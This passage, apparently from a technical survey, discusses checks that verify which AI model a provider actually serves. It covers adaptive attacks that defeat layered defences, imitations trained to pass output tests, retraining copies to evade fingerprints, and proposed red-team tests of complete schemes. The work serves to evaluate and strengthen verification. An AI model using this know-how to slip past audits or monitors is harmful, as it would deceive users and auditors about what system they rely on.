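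An intruder who wants to change the model's behaviour doesn't need to save money, and may need to alter only one answer. Auditing 1 percent of requests can make routine substitution unprofitable if the fine is large enough, but it misses a single altered answer at least 99 percent of the time. A scheme therefore needs separate test results for attackers who want to save money and those who want to change the model's behaviour.

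### Why separate tests of each layer mislead

Suppose testers spend 50,000 dollars trying to beat an output test and another 50,000 trying to beat an activation audit, and each attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time. If some way of cheating leaves the activation record intact, a real attacker with 100,000 dollars can spend it all on the output test, and nobody has measured how often an attack with that budget succeeds.

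The relevant number is the attacker's best result over every way of dividing the budget B:

max over b₁ + … + b_k ≤ B of P(all checks pass | b₁, …, b_k)

Here b_i is the budget for check i. Testing each check separately fixes every b_i in advance and doesn't show whether the checks fail on the same answers. It can also overstate the attacker's strength, because an imitation that has to pass several checks at once may do worse on each.

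Testers who try several attacks on one scheme can underestimate its weakness if they report only the attack with the highest overall success rate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends scoring each case by the attack that works best on it. Suppose one way of cheating passes on 40 of 100 requests and another passes on a different 40. Reporting either method alone gives 40 percent, but a provider that can choose the right method for each request succeeds on 80 percent.

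The same paper defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been fully specified. So if the designers repair the scheme, the testers need a new attack that accounts for the repair. Repeating the old attack would show only that the repair stops that attack.

### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers learned these lessons from adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that a classifier mislabels. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested whether several weak defences combine into a strong one. It measured how much an attacker who knew the defences had to distort an image to get past them. A strong combination should require much more distortion than its best component alone.

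Attacks defeated all three combinations of defences tested. The first compared the classifier's answers on the original image, a version with fewer shades and a smoothed version. On handwritten digits, beating it took 23 percent more distortion than beating the stronger component alone, and on small colour photographs it took no more. The second, a group of specialist classifiers, took 81 percent more distortion to beat than a single classifier, but every attack still succeeded. The third joined three detectors designed separately by different researchers. It raised the required distortion from 0.11 to 0.18, still too little for a person to notice.

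Of the images built to fool one detector, 96 percent also fooled a second, so adding the second would have caught only 4 percent of them. But only 21 percent of the images built to fool the second detector also fooled the first. Testers therefore need to build attacks against each check in turn, because attacks built against only one may not reveal how much the checks' weaknesses overlap.

By 2020, most designers of such defences were testing them against adaptive attacks, but many of the tests were poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, although nearly all had already undergone adaptive testing. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues recommend finding the one or two components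 on which a complicated defence depends and concentrating the attack on those. They also say that people must design these attacks by hand. A leading automated tool only partly succeeded against two defences that the team broke completely.

In one case, an extra layer seems to have weakened a defence. A defence that combined masking and reconstructing images with training on altered images left the classifier correct on 32 percent of images under attack, while training on altered images alone gave more than 40 percent. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used during the combined training was too weak to prepare the model for stronger ones. Adding a check to a verification scheme can also weaken it, if the new check makes a downgrade attack possible.

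The pattern has continued with language models. Nasr and colleagues got past twelve defences against misuse and hidden instructions, although the reported attack success rates for most of the defences were near zero.

### How far the lesson applies to cryptography

Output tests resemble the image detectors in that their error rates come from experiments and an attacker can gradually improve a substitute until it passes. Sound cryptographic proofs are different because, as Nasr and colleagues explain, formal security covers every attacker within a stated limit on computing power, including those nobody has thought of. For NanoZK, Wang assumes that no attacker can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash or break the underlying proof system. Under those assumptions, making a small model more like the large one does not help an attacker produce a valid proof.

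The advice to look for the weakest component still applies, because a theorem covers only the statement it proves, as Gong and colleagues showed for zero-knowledge proofs. A team testing a layered scheme should spend little time on the hash function and instead examine how users obtain the commitment, whether the verifier's code matches the protocol, and who can reach the attestation keys. In activation audits, testers should also try to exploit the tolerance for rounding differences, which is based on experiments.

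### Public methods with secret questions

Kerckhoffs's principle favours publishing the method, but an output test works better if the provider doesn't know the questions. Carlini and colleagues accept a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract it. A random number chosen afresh for each use qualifies, but a fixed random value added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

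An experiment from October 2026 shows what such a secret can achieve. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by how its layers transform a text. For each layer, the method records how large the change is relative to the layer's input, how that ratio differs from the previous layer's, and how far the text's representation has moved from its starting point. If a representation has length 10 and a layer moves it by 2, the first number is 0.2. Two models count as a match if the average similarity between their records, which ranges from −1 to 1, is at least 0.5. With this threshold, the method correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models.

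The method is meant to show that someone has copied an owner's model, so the attacker tries to make a copy look unrelated. Tang and colleagues gave the attacker the complete algorithm but not the owner's 200 test texts, known as probes. The attacker retrained copies of two models, Falcon3-7b and Qwen3-1.7b, using 200 probes of its own. Similarity fell towards −1 on those probes but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's private ones. Stronger attacks mostly made the copies worse at their normal tasks.

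This supports private probes but doesn't show that they would stop substitution, because the attacker here wanted to avoid a true match, while a provider substituting a model wants a false one. The method also needs access to the model's internal states. Tang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on only two models and left stronger attacks to future work.

In the imitation study by Zhang and colleagues, the provider didn't know the exact questions either, yet its imitations often passed. One likely reason is that the provider knew which family the questions came from, whereas Tang and colleagues took the attacker's probes and the owner's from different datasets, one about common misconceptions and the other about toxic language. Zhang and colleagues' mathematical analysis also suggests that imitation is easier when the questions are simple and alike. Keeping the wording secret therefore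 probably helps little unless the questions are also varied.

Secret questions do not stay secret for long on a hosted service, because the provider receives each one when the auditor asks it. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 questions, draws 100 at random for each audit, and then returns them to the pool. After 50 audits, the provider has seen about 39 percent of the pool. If the auditor discards used questions instead, the provider sees only new questions in each audit, but the pool runs out after 100 audits. Tang and colleagues found that their scores became stable with 100 to 200 probes, so a fresh set need not be large, but someone must still run the genuine model on it to get reference answers.

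New questions of the same type may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues found that a provider could keep adapting as the tests changed, so auditors should also vary the topics and formats, and send their questions from ordinary accounts.

An auditor can make this process checkable by publishing the program that generates the questions and a hiding commitment to its random seed. During the audit, the provider knows the method but not the questions. Afterwards the auditor reveals the seed, and anyone can regenerate the questions and confirm that they match the commitment. The next audit needs a new seed. In the scheme for marking reasoning summaries, Zhang and colleagues rely on an auditor who holds the secret material, so outsiders have to trust the auditor. Activation audits need no such secret, because the provider commits to its record first.

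*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) advises designers to use questions that look like natural requests, avoid checks that depend on a verbatim answer, and keep fingerprints independent so that learning one doesn't expose the others.

### What each scheme has faced

A scheme's guarantee can be proved, tested or assumed, and many schemes mix the three. *FlashProve-Next*, for example, includes 28 modules of machine-checked mathematics, though part of the proof that the system hides its secrets is still open. It also rejected all 14 prepared attempts at cheating. Such attempts can expose programming errors, but they are not a random sample of what an attacker might try, so the result doesn't give an error rate. *Sable* leaves a machine-checked proof of its protocol to future work.

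In the table, "assumed" means that the check depends on a condition that no proof or experiment has established, such as a key staying secret.

| Scheme | Kind of guarantee | Strongest attacker covered or tried | An attacker left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed model files | Assumed: the signing key stays secret | Someone who deletes a signed file | A provider that loads another model |
| Hardware attestation | Assumed: the chip keeps its keys | A person with physical access, who recovered keys | That same person, under the chip makers' own rules |
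| FlashProve | Protocol proved; programs tested | Any attacker within the theorem's limits | One who exploits a software error or supplies the wrong commitment |
| *FlashProve-Next* | Partly proved, partly tested | 14 prepared attempts at cheating | A provider that alters a small share of the computation |
| NanoZK, by Wang | Proved under cryptographic assumptions | Any attacker within those assumptions | One with a large quantum computer |
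| TOPLOC | Tested | Other models and altered prompts | A provider that writes with one model and makes the record with another |
| Liu's feature traces | Tested | Imitations trained with knowledge of the probes | A provider that retrains a whole model |
| TensorCommitments, by Baser and colleagues | Openings proved; detection tested | 100 attacks, each run with ten random seeds | A provider that commits to numbers from another computation |
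| DFA, from *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* | Tested | 240 substitutions between existing models | A provider that adapts to the test |
| LLMmap and the MMD test | Tested | Imitations trained with knowledge of the test | A provider that retrains a whole model |
| Trajectory fingerprints, by Tang and colleagues | Tested | A copier who knows the algorithm but not the probes | A provider that wants a false match |

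### No test of a complete scheme

No published study appears to have tested a complete scheme, with signed files, attestation, activation audits and output tests, against a single adaptive attacker. The closest work covers only parts of such a scheme. Zhang and colleagues subjected one imitation to three tests at once, but all were output tests. Trail of Bits examined many connected parts of WhatsApp's private AI system, but its audit focused more on the security of users' messages than on model substitution.

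For a full test, organisers could build a service in which they know which model produced each answer. The attacking team would receive the documentation, the source code and a budget based on what a real provider could save in a year. Some runs should involve no cheating, so that the organisers can measure false rejections under the same rules. The organisers should count distinct strategies separately from repeated trials, because a thousand runs of one failed strategy reveal little about whether a different strategy would work.

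If the team defeats the scheme, the designers can repair it and let the team attack the new version. If the team fails, the organisers can remove one layer at a time and repeat the attack, similar to the component-by-component studies that Tramèr and colleagues recommend. If removing a layer makes no difference, that layer may be unnecessary, or the team may not have found the attack the layer prevents.
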